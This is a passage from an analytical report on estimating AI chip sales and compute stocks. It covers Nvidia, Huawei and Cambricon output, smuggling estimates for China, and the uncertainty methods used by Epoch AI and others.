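| Microsoft, Google and Amazon ordered 1.46–2.16 million GB200s | *State of AI* report | Nvidia: 1.8 million, including Oracle | Confirmed for the total only |
| Nvidia would sell 5 million Blackwells in 2025 | LessWrong post | About 3.8 million, based on Huang's count and later revenue | Contradicted: 30% too high |
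| Oracle would pay $40 billion for 400,000 GB200s | *Financial Times* | Rack prices imply about $20 billion; about 200,000 in place by March 2026 | Price contradicted; final count untestable so far |
| Five hyperscalers provided 53% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026 | Epoch AI | Nvidia's first Hyperscale figure: 54% | Confirmed for the total only |
| Large cloud companies' share of rack purchases would fall in 2026 | TrendForce | Nvidia's Hyperscale share fell from 59% to 50% | Direction confirmed; level untestable |

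## Estimating chips in China

The methods described so far mostly start from company accounts, and few accounts cover AI chips in China. Huawei does not report its chip sales, and its foundry, SMIC, does not publish its output by customer. Some Nvidia chips reach China in breach of US export controls, and Nvidia records them as sales to other buyers. Cambricon, a smaller chip designer listed in Shanghai, does report how many units it made and sold in its annual report. For the other chips, analysts have to work from component stocks, company plans, court documents and press reports.

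### Huawei's Ascend chips in 2025

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output differ by a factor of four. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), a SemiAnalysis article, gives the highest. Epoch AI collected several others, including one from the US Commerce Department, and settled on a figure close to SemiAnalysis's. The last column below counts one logic die for each 910B and two for each 910C.

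| Source of estimate | 910B | 910C | Total | Logic dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 | 1.46 million |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 | 1.05 million |
| Bloomberg | – | about 300,000 | – | – |
| US Commerce Department | – | – | 200,000 | 0.2–0.4 million |
| Epoch AI | about 200,000 | about 600,000 | 800,000 | 1.4 million |

The first two totals are only 15% apart, but SemiAnalysis's mix of chips needs 39% more dies than Bernstein's. The gap in computing power is even larger. At about 0.34 H100e per 910B and 0.79 per 910C, SemiAnalysis's mix comes to 570,000 H100e and Bernstein's to 400,000. The two sources disagree about the actual mix, and Bloomberg's figure for the 910C is closer to Bernstein's. Epoch AI preferred the higher figure because SemiAnalysis published far more detail, while the other analysts' numbers appeared only in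 press reports.

The Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 may have a different scope. Epoch AI suggests that it covers only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. That explanation is incomplete, because China produced very little HBM in 2025, and probably far fewer than 200,000 chips had both Chinese dies and Chinese HBM. A count that excluded chips with TSMC dies but included those with foreign memory would fit the figure better.

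Patel and colleagues reject the 200,000 figure because SMIC would need only a single-digit percentage of its advanced capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies. The arithmetic supports them. About 77 dies of 665 mm² fit on a wafer, and the reported yield for the 910C is nearly 40%, so a million good dies would take:

1,000,000 ÷ (77 × 0.40) ≈ 32,500 wafers

That is 2,700 wafers a month, or 6% of the 45,000 a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to have capacity for by the end of 2025. But the calculation estimates what SMIC could have made for Huawei, and its actual output may have been much lower.

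Estimates for 2024 are similarly split. The *Financial Times* reported 200,000 910Bs, while SemiAnalysis, Bernstein and the Chinese news site 36kr gave 400,000 to 450,000. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* gives the lower number, but Epoch AI now uses 400,000 910Bs and 50,000 910Cs.

### The dies from TSMC

SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2.9 million TSMC dies has led to more than one chip count. The dies are enough for at most 1.45 million 910Cs, but SemiAnalysis's *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* divides them into 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, a total of 1.85 million chips.

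The cost of the wafers gives a rough check. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, or $172 for each of the 2.9 million dies. If 75% of the 77 dies on a wafer worked, a wafer would have cost about $10,000. That price is plausible for a 7 nm process, given that Epoch AI assumes $17,000 for the newer wafers used in Nvidia's B200.

The stock was large enough to supply Huawei for two years. The chips in SemiAnalysis's estimates for 2024 and 2025 would need about 2 million dies in total, or 2.5 million if a fifth of packages failed. Huawei could therefore have reached 805,000 chips in 2025 with few dies from SMIC, so that figure is weak evidence about China's own manufacturing.

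Die output is also a poor guide to the number of finished chips. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is nearly twice their estimate of finished Ascends from all sources, because Huawei did not have enough HBM for all the dies. Patel and colleagues also use "production" and "shipped" for the same figures, and Huawei does not publish the chip inventory data needed to separate the two.

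### How much memory Huawei had

Patel and colleagues estimate that China obtained 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, including 11.4 million directly from Samsung, most of it before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. A 910C needs 128 gigabytes, or eight 16-gigabyte stacks, so 13 million stacks would supply about 1.6 million chips.

That is a maximum, because it assumes that Huawei received every stack and that no package failed. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and that 80% of packages worked. It then subtracts the memory Huawei had used by the end of 2025:

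| Step | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| Huawei's share: 13 million stacks × 16 × 80% | 166.4 |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs (64 gigabytes each) and 610,000 910Cs, including failed packages | −121.6 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 44.8 |

With the same packaging losses, 44.8 million gigabytes is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. This estimate is sensitive to errors in its inputs because it is a small difference between two large, uncertain numbers. If Huawei had received 90% of the stacks, it would have had enough left for 410,000 chips, and if it had received 70%, it would have had enough for only 150,000.

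### Huawei in 2026

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei would make fewer Ascends in 2026 than in 2025 unless it obtained more foreign HBM. They expected CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI has since published a median estimate of 1.5 million Ascends for 2026:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
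|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM left from earlier years | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The two forecasts roughly agree on what Chinese HBM can support, but half of Epoch AI's total, 750,000 Ascends, comes from the 950PR, which probably uses slower, more plentiful memory instead of HBM. Patel and colleagues had mentioned that option but considered it unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage of running a model where memory speed matters least. Dividing China's HBM supply by the memory in each chip would now leave these chips out of the estimate.

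*The Wall Street Journal* also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match with Epoch AI's estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI took its figure of 750,000 950PRs from a press report of Huawei's plans. Shipments of the 950DT also depend on production that was due to start only in the second half of the year.

The estimate of smuggled HBM is the least certain part. Analysts suspect two distributors of Samsung products of supplying China. Epoch AI treated these distributors' revenue above its usual level as HBM sales at $15 a gigabyte, and calls the result speculative. About 230,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on this estimate, including the 80,000 950DTs in the table. The other 150,000 are 910Cs, for which Huawei would have had memory left only because it used smuggled HBM in 2025.

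Epoch AI's estimates rise by 88% in units, from 800,000 to 1.5 million, but by only 66% in computing power, from 530,000 to 880,000 H100e. Computing power grows more slowly because a 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, less than the older 910C.

In autumn 2026, Huawei's Eric Xu said that Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). His claim does little to narrow the range, because Nvidia's legal sales there had fallen so far that Huawei could have passed them by selling a small fraction of 1.5 million chips.

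### Cambricon's published units

Cambricon reported that it produced 127,673 units in 2025 and sold 117,436. Both figures include small "edge" chips for use outside data centres. Epoch AI removes these to estimate sales of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main accelerator:

1. Cambricon's unit sales grew 201.57% in 2025, so it sold about 38,900 units in 2024.
2. Production grew 409.84%, so it made about 25,000 units in 2024. Epoch AI takes this as the number of Siyuan 590s sold that year, which leaves 13,900 edge chips.
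3. Edge chips brought in 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or 471 yuan each.
4. Edge revenue in 2025 was 3.39 million yuan. At the same price, that is about 7,200 chips.

The last step is a subtraction:

117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 accelerators

The second step is the weakest, because the 25,000 units were Cambricon's production of all its chips. The company sold more chips than it made in 2024, so it must have drawn on stock, and the totals don't show that this stock was only edge chips. The error for 2025 is small. Cambricon sold 103,000 accelerators if edge chips cost half as much as Epoch AI assumes, and 117,436 if it sold no edge chips.

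The 2024 figure needs a separate check, and Cambricon's largest customer provides one. That customer, widely thought to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for 79.1% of Cambricon's revenue. Press reports say ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which implies total sales of:

20,000 ÷ 0.791 ≈ 25,300

If all 38,900 units had been accelerators, the same customer would have bought nearly 31,000. The check assumes that every customer paid the same price, although Epoch AI suspects that ByteDance got a steep discount. If ByteDance paid 20% less than the others, the total falls only to about 24,200. The press figure of 20,000 is a bigger concern because any error in it would change the total proportionally.

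Dividing revenue by units gives an average price of about 58,800 yuan ($8,500) in 2025, up from 46,600 yuan in 2024. The 2025 price is just below the market range of 60,000 to 80,000 yuan reported that September, which is consistent with the largest buyers still getting discounts.

At about 0.26 H100e each, the 110,000 accelerators equal about 29,000 H100e, roughly 5% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei that year. Bloomberg reported that Cambricon was aiming for 500,000 units in 2026, including up to 300,000 Siyuan 590s and 690s (the 690 is its next model). HBM supply could prevent that, because 300,000 chips with 80 gigabytes each would need 24 million gigabytes. Epoch AI assumes that companies other than Huawei receive a quarter of CXMT's output, or about 8 million gigabytes under SemiAnalysis's forecast. Cambricon would have to share that with other Chinese designers and get the rest from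 older stocks or from abroad.

### Nvidia's legal sales

Most of the Nvidia chips legally sold to China since early 2024 have been H20s. Nvidia sold about a million of them in 2024 for just over $12 billion, and another $4.6 billion worth in spring 2025, before the export restrictions. At Epoch AI's middle price of $11,400 for 2025, that year's sales come to about 400,000 chips, for a total of 1.4 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts China's total H20 imports higher, at almost $18 billion, or about 1.5 million chips at $12,000 each.

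Together, these H20s equal only about 220,000 H100s in computing power because the chip is slow. The million sold in 2024 had about as much computing power as 190,000 Huawei 910Cs, so comparing Nvidia's and Huawei's unit counts for that year greatly overstates Nvidia's lead.

Before the H20, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, modified versions of the A100 and H100. The US government banned those sales in October 2023. Nvidia did not publish revenue for either chip, so Epoch AI infers their sales from China's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which was 19% in the relevant period. Its median estimate for all legal sales to China since 2022 is 400,000 H100e, including about 180,000 from chips other than the H20.

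The United States later allowed Nvidia to export the H200, which is much faster than the H20, under licence. Epoch AI found that Nvidia had shipped none under the new licences by the end of its quarter to January 2026. Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said on 17 November that Nvidia would no longer ship licensed Hopper products to China. Nvidia also assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China in its forecast for the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer.

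Kress's statement gave no figure for earlier shipments. Nvidia's revenue by customer headquarters gives a loose upper limit for one quarter. Customers based in China bought $4.6 billion of all Nvidia products in the quarter to April 2026, enough for 180,000 H200s at the 2025 price of $25,600. The true number must be lower, because that revenue also includes gaming GPUs and equipment that Chinese companies use abroad. Nvidia's inventory of 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025 does not show how many reached China.

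### Smuggled chips

Nvidia counts smuggled chips as sales to other buyers, so smuggling changes estimates of who holds its chips but not of how many it sold. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report from the US think tank Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated how many chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Their median estimate was about 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

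Grunewald and Fist extrapolated from known cases, using a simulation that draws thousands of possible values for each uncertain input. They also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 GPUs for server listings and 400 for card listings. Grunewald and Fist put the total at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They describe these data as patchy and probably unreliable. Several sellers might advertise the same chips, and chips already sold would not appear.

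Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025 and made two separate counts. The first starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted or that are missing from where they should be. These add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two cases provide almost 90% of the computing power:

- US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100e. The indictment specifically says that $510 million of the servers reached China, and Epoch AI's model uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion.
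- Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 come to 111,000 H100e. They may not have gone to China, so the model allows for the possibility that none did.

Epoch AI reduces the total to account for false or exaggerated allegations, then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks investigators and reporters have found. It estimates that share at 25%, with a 90% interval of 10% to 80%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The median estimate is 530,000 H100e, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the alleged 282,000 reached China. Dividing 130,000 by 80% gives 160,000, and dividing by 10% gives 1.3 million, so uncertainty about the detection rate explains most of the estimate's 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

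The second count multiplies the number of sellers in China by the chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI follows Grunewald and Fist in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The low ends of both ranges give fewer than 8,000 chips, and the high ends give 1.8 million. The geometric midpoints, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips each, give 118,000. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the midpoint estimate to 144,000. For both years together, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

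Epoch AI combines the two counts to get a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The combined interval is narrower because the simulation averages the two counts, so an error in one often offsets an error in the other. It may be too narrow, because some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, and chips that journalists saw on sale may be the ones prosecutors say were diverted.

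Other estimates are similar, but they share much of the same reasoning. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, used Grunewald and Fist's 2024 estimate to project smuggling in 2025 and reached a two-year total of 452,000 H100e. Epoch AI's total is higher partly because it assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, which have much more computing power than H100s.

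Trade statistics provide more independent evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the $3.2 billion difference were all smuggled AI servers, with the same mix and prices as in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 100,000 chips, or 180,000 H100e. Some of the difference could come from ordinary servers or from the two countries recording trade differently. Adding this estimate to the 282,000 H100e in the alleged cases could also count some chips twice, because the missing Megaspeed chips were also meant for data centres in Malaysia.

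## Combining the estimates and stating their uncertainty

An estimate of chip sales combines several uncertain numbers, so it needs a range as well as a central figure. Epoch AI mostly uses Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. Calculating just twice, once with every input at its lowest and once with every input at its highest, gives too wide a range because the inputs are unlikely all to be at their extremes together.

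### A worked simulation

Suppose an analyst thinks that Nvidia earned $24 billion to $26 billion from data-centre hardware in one quarter, that the H100 and H200 brought in 70% to 80% of it, and that they sold for $25,000 to $32,000 each. The price range is Epoch AI's for 2024, and the other two are illustrations. The first three draws might be:

| Draw | Hardware revenue | H100 and H200 share | Price | Chips |
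|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.3 billion | 73% | $30,100 | 614,000 |
| 2 | $24.6 billion | 78% | $26,400 | 727,000 |
| 3 | $25.9 billion | 71% | $28,900 | 636,000 |

After 10,000 draws, the analyst sorts the results. About 500 fall below 571,000 chips and 500 above 765,000, so those two numbers are the ends of the 90% interval. The median is 661,000. Combining the extreme values would have given a range of 525,000 to 832,000, which is almost 60% wider.

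These results come from treating each input range as the 90% interval of a log-normal distribution, in which errors are proportional and a price can never be negative. Epoch AI switched its AMD and TPU prices to this distribution in January 2026 and found that the change made little difference. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components specifies 10,000 draws, which is plenty, since running the example again would typically move the ends of the interval by only about 0.2%.

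Most of the uncertainty comes from the price. If the analyst knew the price exactly, the interval would shrink to 611,000 to 714,000. Knowing the product share exactly would help much less, leaving an interval of 580,000 to 753,000.

### When quarters share an error

Adding quarters together requires another assumption, about whether their errors are related. In January 2026, Epoch AI published these estimates for the H100 and H200:

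| Quarter of 2024 | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 467,000 | 551,000 | 647,000 |
| Second | 552,000 | 649,000 | 762,000 |
| Third | 676,000 | 791,000 | 930,000 |
| Fourth | 580,000 | 681,000 | 797,000 |

The medians add up to 2.67 million. If the quarters' errors were independent, an overestimate in one would often offset an underestimate in another, and the interval for the year would be about 2.47 million to 2.90 million. If all four quarters were wrong by the same proportion, the interval would be the sums of the columns, 2.28 million to 3.14 million, which is twice as wide. *How many GPUs are markets expecting*, an online post that infers GPU production from Nvidia's market value, likewise notes that drawing a simulation's inputs independently lets some of the uncertainty cancel.

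Price errors are probably shared across quarters. Epoch AI uses a single price range for the whole of 2024, so if the true average was $31,000, the count is too high in every quarter. Errors in the product share are more likely to vary from quarter to quarter. Treating only the price error as shared gives an interval of roughly 2.34 million to 3.06 million, which is much closer to the wide interval than to the narrow one.

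Jensen Huang's total of 3 million Blackwell packages provides a check on Epoch AI's intervals. Epoch AI's medians for the same period add up to 2.54 million. If the errors were independent, the top of the 90% interval for the total would be about 2.7 million. Even if every error were shared, it would be only 2.97 million, the sum of the 95th percentiles. A 90% interval should miss one time in ten, so one miss proves little, but it suggests that the ranges for Blackwell were too narrow or that the model had an error the simulation didn't cover.

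Other errors offset each other. Revenue wrongly credited to Hopper is missing from Blackwell, so moving $1 billion from Hopper to Blackwell removes 35,500 Hopper chips and adds 26,900 Blackwell chips. The total chip count falls by only 8,600, but total computing power rises by about 32,500 H100e.

Shared errors also affect comparisons between companies, as Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership explains. Suppose Nvidia sold between 4 million and 6 million chips, of which one company bought 21% and another 18%. The first company's range is 840,000 to 1.26 million and the second's is 720,000 to 1.08 million. The ranges overlap, but the first company bought a sixth more chips whatever the total was.

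### Which errors matter most

Errors can come from the price, the product mix, the timing, the division among customers, or the definition of what counts as a chip sold. The table ranks them by how much they could change three totals: Nvidia's 4 million GPUs in fiscal 2025, Google's roughly 2.4 million TPUs in 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2s through the end of 2025. Epoch AI's Trainium2 model uses a count of chips at two campuses instead of a price.

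| Rank | Nvidia | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Definition: −25% if the H20 is left out | Price: −19% to +21% | Definition: +14% to +71% if older chips are included |
| 2 | Price: −14% to +15% | Product mix: −14% if $2 billion moves from the v6e to the v7 | Campus count: −25% to +33% |
| 3 | Timing: −5% for calendar 2024 | Customer split: −6% if Google's share of Broadcom's custom revenue is 85% | Customer split: −20% to +25% |
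| 4 | Product mix: +2% if H20 revenue was $2 billion higher | Timing: +5% for calendar 2025 | Product mix: +13% if Trainium3 is included |
| 5 | Customer split: no effect | Definition: little effect in 2025 | Timing: about 10% either way |

The price ranges assume that all of a company's prices are wrong in the same direction. The percentages for older Amazon chips and Trainium3 are relative to the 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon disclosed. The Trainium3 figure uses Morgan Stanley's forecast of 180,000.

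Definition errors are large, but unlike the uncertainty in Nvidia's prices, they can be avoided by writing carefully, for example by stating whether a total includes the H20. The effect of a definition also changes over time. Counting each Blackwell die as a GPU would have added only 7% to Nvidia's total in fiscal 2025, when Blackwell sales had just begun, but it would raise Huang's cumulative count of Hoppers and Blackwells from 7 million to 10 million.

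Annual totals depend on which 12 months they cover, and the companies' fiscal years don't match the calendar. Epoch AI's medians for Nvidia in calendar 2024 add up to 3.8 million chips. This total is low partly because it leaves out January 2025, when Blackwell sales were growing quickly. For Google, Epoch AI's estimates work out to about 6,600 TPUs a day in late 2024 and 8,600 a day in October 2025. If the October rate continued, replacing November and December 2024 with the same months of 2025 raises the total.

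Nvidia's total doesn't depend on who bought the chips, because Nvidia reports the revenue from all its customers. Epoch AI has to separate Google's spending from the rest of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue, so the split among buyers affects the TPU count. For Amazon, the split determines how many Trainium2s the model adds for users outside the two campuses.

The ranking changes for computing power. At Epoch AI's median prices, $1 billion buys very different amounts, depending on the TPU:

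| TPU | Chips per $1 billion | H100e per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| v5e | 370,000 | 74,000 |
| v5p | 167,000 | 77,000 |
| v6e | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | 83,000 | 194,000 |

Assigning the same spending to the v6e instead of the v5e cuts the estimated number of chips by a third but triples their total computing power. This helps explain why Epoch AI's January 2026 revision to its TPU mix raised estimated computing power by 36% but units by only 5%. The mix was still changing later in the year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100e.

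### Agreement between related sources

Averaging several estimates reduces their error only if they are wrong for different reasons. If each of *n* estimates has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical error of their average is:

σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

The average of five independent estimates, each accurate to within 20%, is accurate to within about 9%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.7, the average is accurate only to within 17%, and the five together are worth about 1.3 independent estimates.

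AI chip estimates share many sources. For example, DIGITIMES's 2025 forecast of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2026 was close to the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and both now look too low. Their agreement was weak evidence that either was right, because DIGITIMES was one of Epoch AI's sources for the range.

Epoch AI also uses figures from the industry forum SemiWiki for year-end packaging capacity from 2023 to 2026. It then compares its results with SemiWiki's estimates of the shares of capacity AMD and Google used in 2025. The results are close, at 8.6% and 8% for AMD and 13% in both for Google. But an error in SemiWiki's view of the whole market could affect both sets of estimates.

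Adjusting one source to fit another has a similar effect. Epoch AI averaged two estimates of how much each hyperscaler bought, one based on Omdia's counts of Hopper chips and the other on Bloomberg's revenue shares. It first scaled Omdia's counts so that the five companies together accounted for 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a figure it chose to match Bloomberg's total with Oracle added. The scaled shares were 18% for Microsoft, 8.4% for Meta, 7.4% for Amazon, 6.3% for Google and 4.7% for Oracle. Scaling was reasonable because Omdia's counts were probably incomplete. But the scaled figures can provide evidence only about the split between companies, since their total came from Bloomberg.

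Company statements also make estimates more similar. Analysts of Nvidia all start from the same reported revenue, and some adjust their estimates to fit the same remarks by its executives. Huawei publishes no comparable figures, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four. Estimates for Nvidia agree more closely because the evidence is better, but also because analysts share much of it.

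Conflicting evidence deserves more attention than it sometimes gets. You et al. estimated 2.5 million Trainium2s, which Amazon's own figure later contradicted. They had cited Morgan Stanley's much lower packaging forecast but judged that it looked too low by then. That forecast, which came from a different part of the supply chain, was the better guide.

### The pricing bug

A disclosed total can't independently test a model whose assumptions have been adjusted to match it. An entry in Epoch AI's change log, dated 29 January 2026, gives an example. Epoch AI found that its Nvidia code was using higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip counts too low. Fixing the bug pushed the estimated number of H100s and H200s above the total that Nvidia had apparently disclosed. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, and the cumulative count ended up almost where it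 had started.

There is a good case for the adjustment. Nvidia knows how many chips it has shipped, while press reports of prices often confuse bare GPUs with servers, so Huang's total is among the best evidence available. Nvidia's compute revenue also includes some server parts, which is a separate reason to raise the price.

A standard way to combine two estimates with independent errors is to weight each by one divided by the square of its error. Suppose the corrected model had given 4.6 million Hoppers, give or take 0.7 million, and Huang's rounded figure meant 4 million, give or take 0.5 million. (These numbers are made up, because Epoch AI doesn't give the count it got after fixing the bug.) The weights are 1 ÷ 0.7² = 2.04 and 1 ÷ 0.5² = 4, so the combined estimate is:

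(2.04 × 4.6 + 4 × 4.0) ÷ 6.04 ≈ 4.2 million

The combined estimate has an error of about 0.4 million, smaller than that of either original estimate. Epoch AI applied the same principle using judgement instead of a formula.

The drawback is that Epoch AI can no longer use Huang's Hopper total to test the model. Once an estimator has changed the price to fit the total, a match between the model and the total is weak evidence that the price is right. For example, when the model had the bug, it gave almost the same total while using prices that Epoch AI never intended. Two errors can also cancel out. If Epoch AI credited Hopper with 10% too much revenue and set its price 10% too high, the Hopper count would be exactly right. The mistake would show up only as a shortfall in the Blackwell count, such as the one Epoch AI's model has.

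If the estimator publishes the count before and after adjusting it to the disclosed total, readers can use the unadjusted count to test the method and the adjusted one as the best estimate. Epoch AI did something similar with Trainium2 by adopting Amazon's figure but also publishing its data-centre model, so readers can see how much the two differ. The estimator can also use one disclosure to set the prices and save the rest for testing. For example, Huang's Hopper total could help set the Hopper price, leaving the Blackwell total as the test.

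### Comparing components used with components supplied

A more demanding test is to check whether there was enough packaging capacity and memory to make all the chips in the estimates. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of cross-check as one use of its data.

Comparing estimated use with supply can reveal overestimates. In 2025, the four largest US designers used about 87% of an estimated 645,000 CoWoS wafers, leaving 84,000. Nvidia used 377,000, so the estimate of its chip count could have been 22% higher before the total exceeded supply. Memory sets a tighter limit. The four designers' purchases left about $3.5 billion of high-bandwidth memory, and Nvidia used $24.3 billion, so a Nvidia count 14% higher would have accounted for the rest. Both percentages assume that Epoch AI's other estimates are right.

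Underestimates are much harder to detect this way. If Epoch AI's Nvidia count is too low, the unexplained remainder grows, and other buyers, idle capacity or unsold stock could account for it.

The memory comparison is more independent than the packaging comparison because its supply figure comes from memory makers' statements and market shares and doesn't depend on an estimate of Nvidia's prices. The packaging figure comes from analysts, who may have used Nvidia's expected orders to estimate TSMC's capacity. Both comparisons also depend on Epoch AI's assumptions about how much of each component a chip needs and how many packages fail. An error in those assumptions could make a wrong chip count appear to fit the supply or a correct one appear to exceed it.

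Comparing whole years reduces the effect of timing errors. If Epoch AI puts chips in the wrong quarter, its demand estimate is too high for one quarter and too low for another, but these errors mostly cancel over a full year.

Some other checks start further from the chipmakers' accounts:

- Epoch AI's *AI data centers* research covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. The chips at those sites set a minimum for the world total. Dividing them by 44% to get a full total would be circular if Epoch AI calculated that share from its own sales estimates.
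- Epoch AI's chip imports data, introduced in October 2026, uses customs records. Customs records come from importers and exporters, so they can reveal errors that company accounts would miss. They have errors of their own, as the mismatch between China's and Malaysia's records of the same server trade shows.
- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* introduces two separate estimates of China's computing power. One tries to count every chip that China has obtained, and the other works out how much computing power it would need to train and run its AI models. A mistake in counting smuggled chips would affect the first without affecting the second.

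### What a published estimate should state

A reader needs enough information to compare an estimate with others and to see what could be wrong with it. For the H100 and H200 in 2024, a full statement might contain:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | Packages, excluding the H20 |
| Stage counted | Sold: Nvidia has booked the revenue, but the chips may not be running |
| Period | Calendar 2024, converted from fiscal quarters |
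| Estimate | 2.67 million |
| 90% interval | 2.3–3.1 million, if price errors are shared across quarters |
| Method | Compute revenue × product share ÷ price |
| Evidence used to adjust it | Huang's cumulative Hopper total |
| Revision history | Estimate of 28 January 2026; price assumptions raised after a bug fix |

Published estimates often omit the evidence used to adjust them. A reader may then mistake a company statement for independent confirmation of an estimate that already relies on it.

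Epoch AI provides most of these items. Its sales table gives dates and percentiles for most chips and marks quarters with incomplete data. Its ownership data is less consistent about the stage at which it counts chips. It usually counts them when the seller books the revenue, but it counts xAI's when a data centre is running.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* page says that most of its intervals span a factor of about two, and that Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon. Yet the January table gave no intervals for Amazon's Trainium chips, which Epoch AI says means it has no probability model for those figures. The same table includes intervals for Huawei, with a warning that they are "relatively unprincipled". A rough range with that warning is more useful than a single number, which readers may take to be exact.

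Rounding also helps convey uncertainty. Epoch AI's table lists 681,252 H100s and H200s for the last quarter of 2024, although the interval is more than 200,000 chips wide. Epoch AI keeps the extra digits because adding unrounded numbers is slightly more accurate. That makes sense in a data file, but "about 680,000" is better when quoting the figure.

Revision histories matter because even two pages about the same data can use different assumptions. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on components puts the delay between finishing a logic wafer and selling the chip at 12 weeks, while its methodology uses 10. With a 12-week delay, 92% of the wafers for a quarter's sales would have been finished in the previous quarter, compared with 77% at 10 weeks. The two pages also give slightly different totals for component spending in 2025, roughly $53 billion and $52.1 billion. A version number and date on each page would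 show which assumptions produced which figures.

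## From chips sold to computing power held by firms and countries

An analyst estimates the existing stock of computing power by adding up quarterly chip sales, converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e), subtracting retired chips and allowing for those not yet running.

### The world total

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 16 million H100e by September 2025. Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts shipments in the next quarter at 4.5 million H100e: 2.96 million from Nvidia, 976,000 from Google, 226,000 from AMD, 221,000 from Amazon and 132,000 from Huawei.

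| Step | Million H100e |
|---|---|
| Sold by the end of September 2025 | 16.0 |
| Sold from October to December | +4.5 |
| **Sold by the end of 2025** | **20.5** |
| Retired, if chips last three years | −0.3 |
| Not yet running, if installation takes a quarter | −4.5 |
| **Running at the end of 2025** | **15.7** |

Epoch AI rounds the total sold to 20 million without deducting retired chips, although its sales methodology puts a chip's life at three to six years. If chips last three years, those sold in 2022 would be retired by the end of 2025. Nvidia's compute revenue for that period, $11.3 billion, corresponds to about 900,000 A100s, or 0.3 million H100e at 0.32 H100e each. Retirements will matter more in 2028, when, on the same assumption, the more than 13 million H100e sold in 2025 would be retired.

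The installation delay has a much larger effect. If it were two quarters instead of one, only about 12 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave an earlier total of more than 15 million H100e in January 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that those chips needed over 10 gigawatts of power. The Nvidia data behind the 15 million figure probably ended in October 2025, so most of the increase to 20 million comes from one more quarter of sales rather than growth since January.

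Growth rates also need a label, because some describe the stock of computing power and others describe new sales. The stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the computing power sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Quarterly sales grew roughly sixfold in 2023. Signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant.

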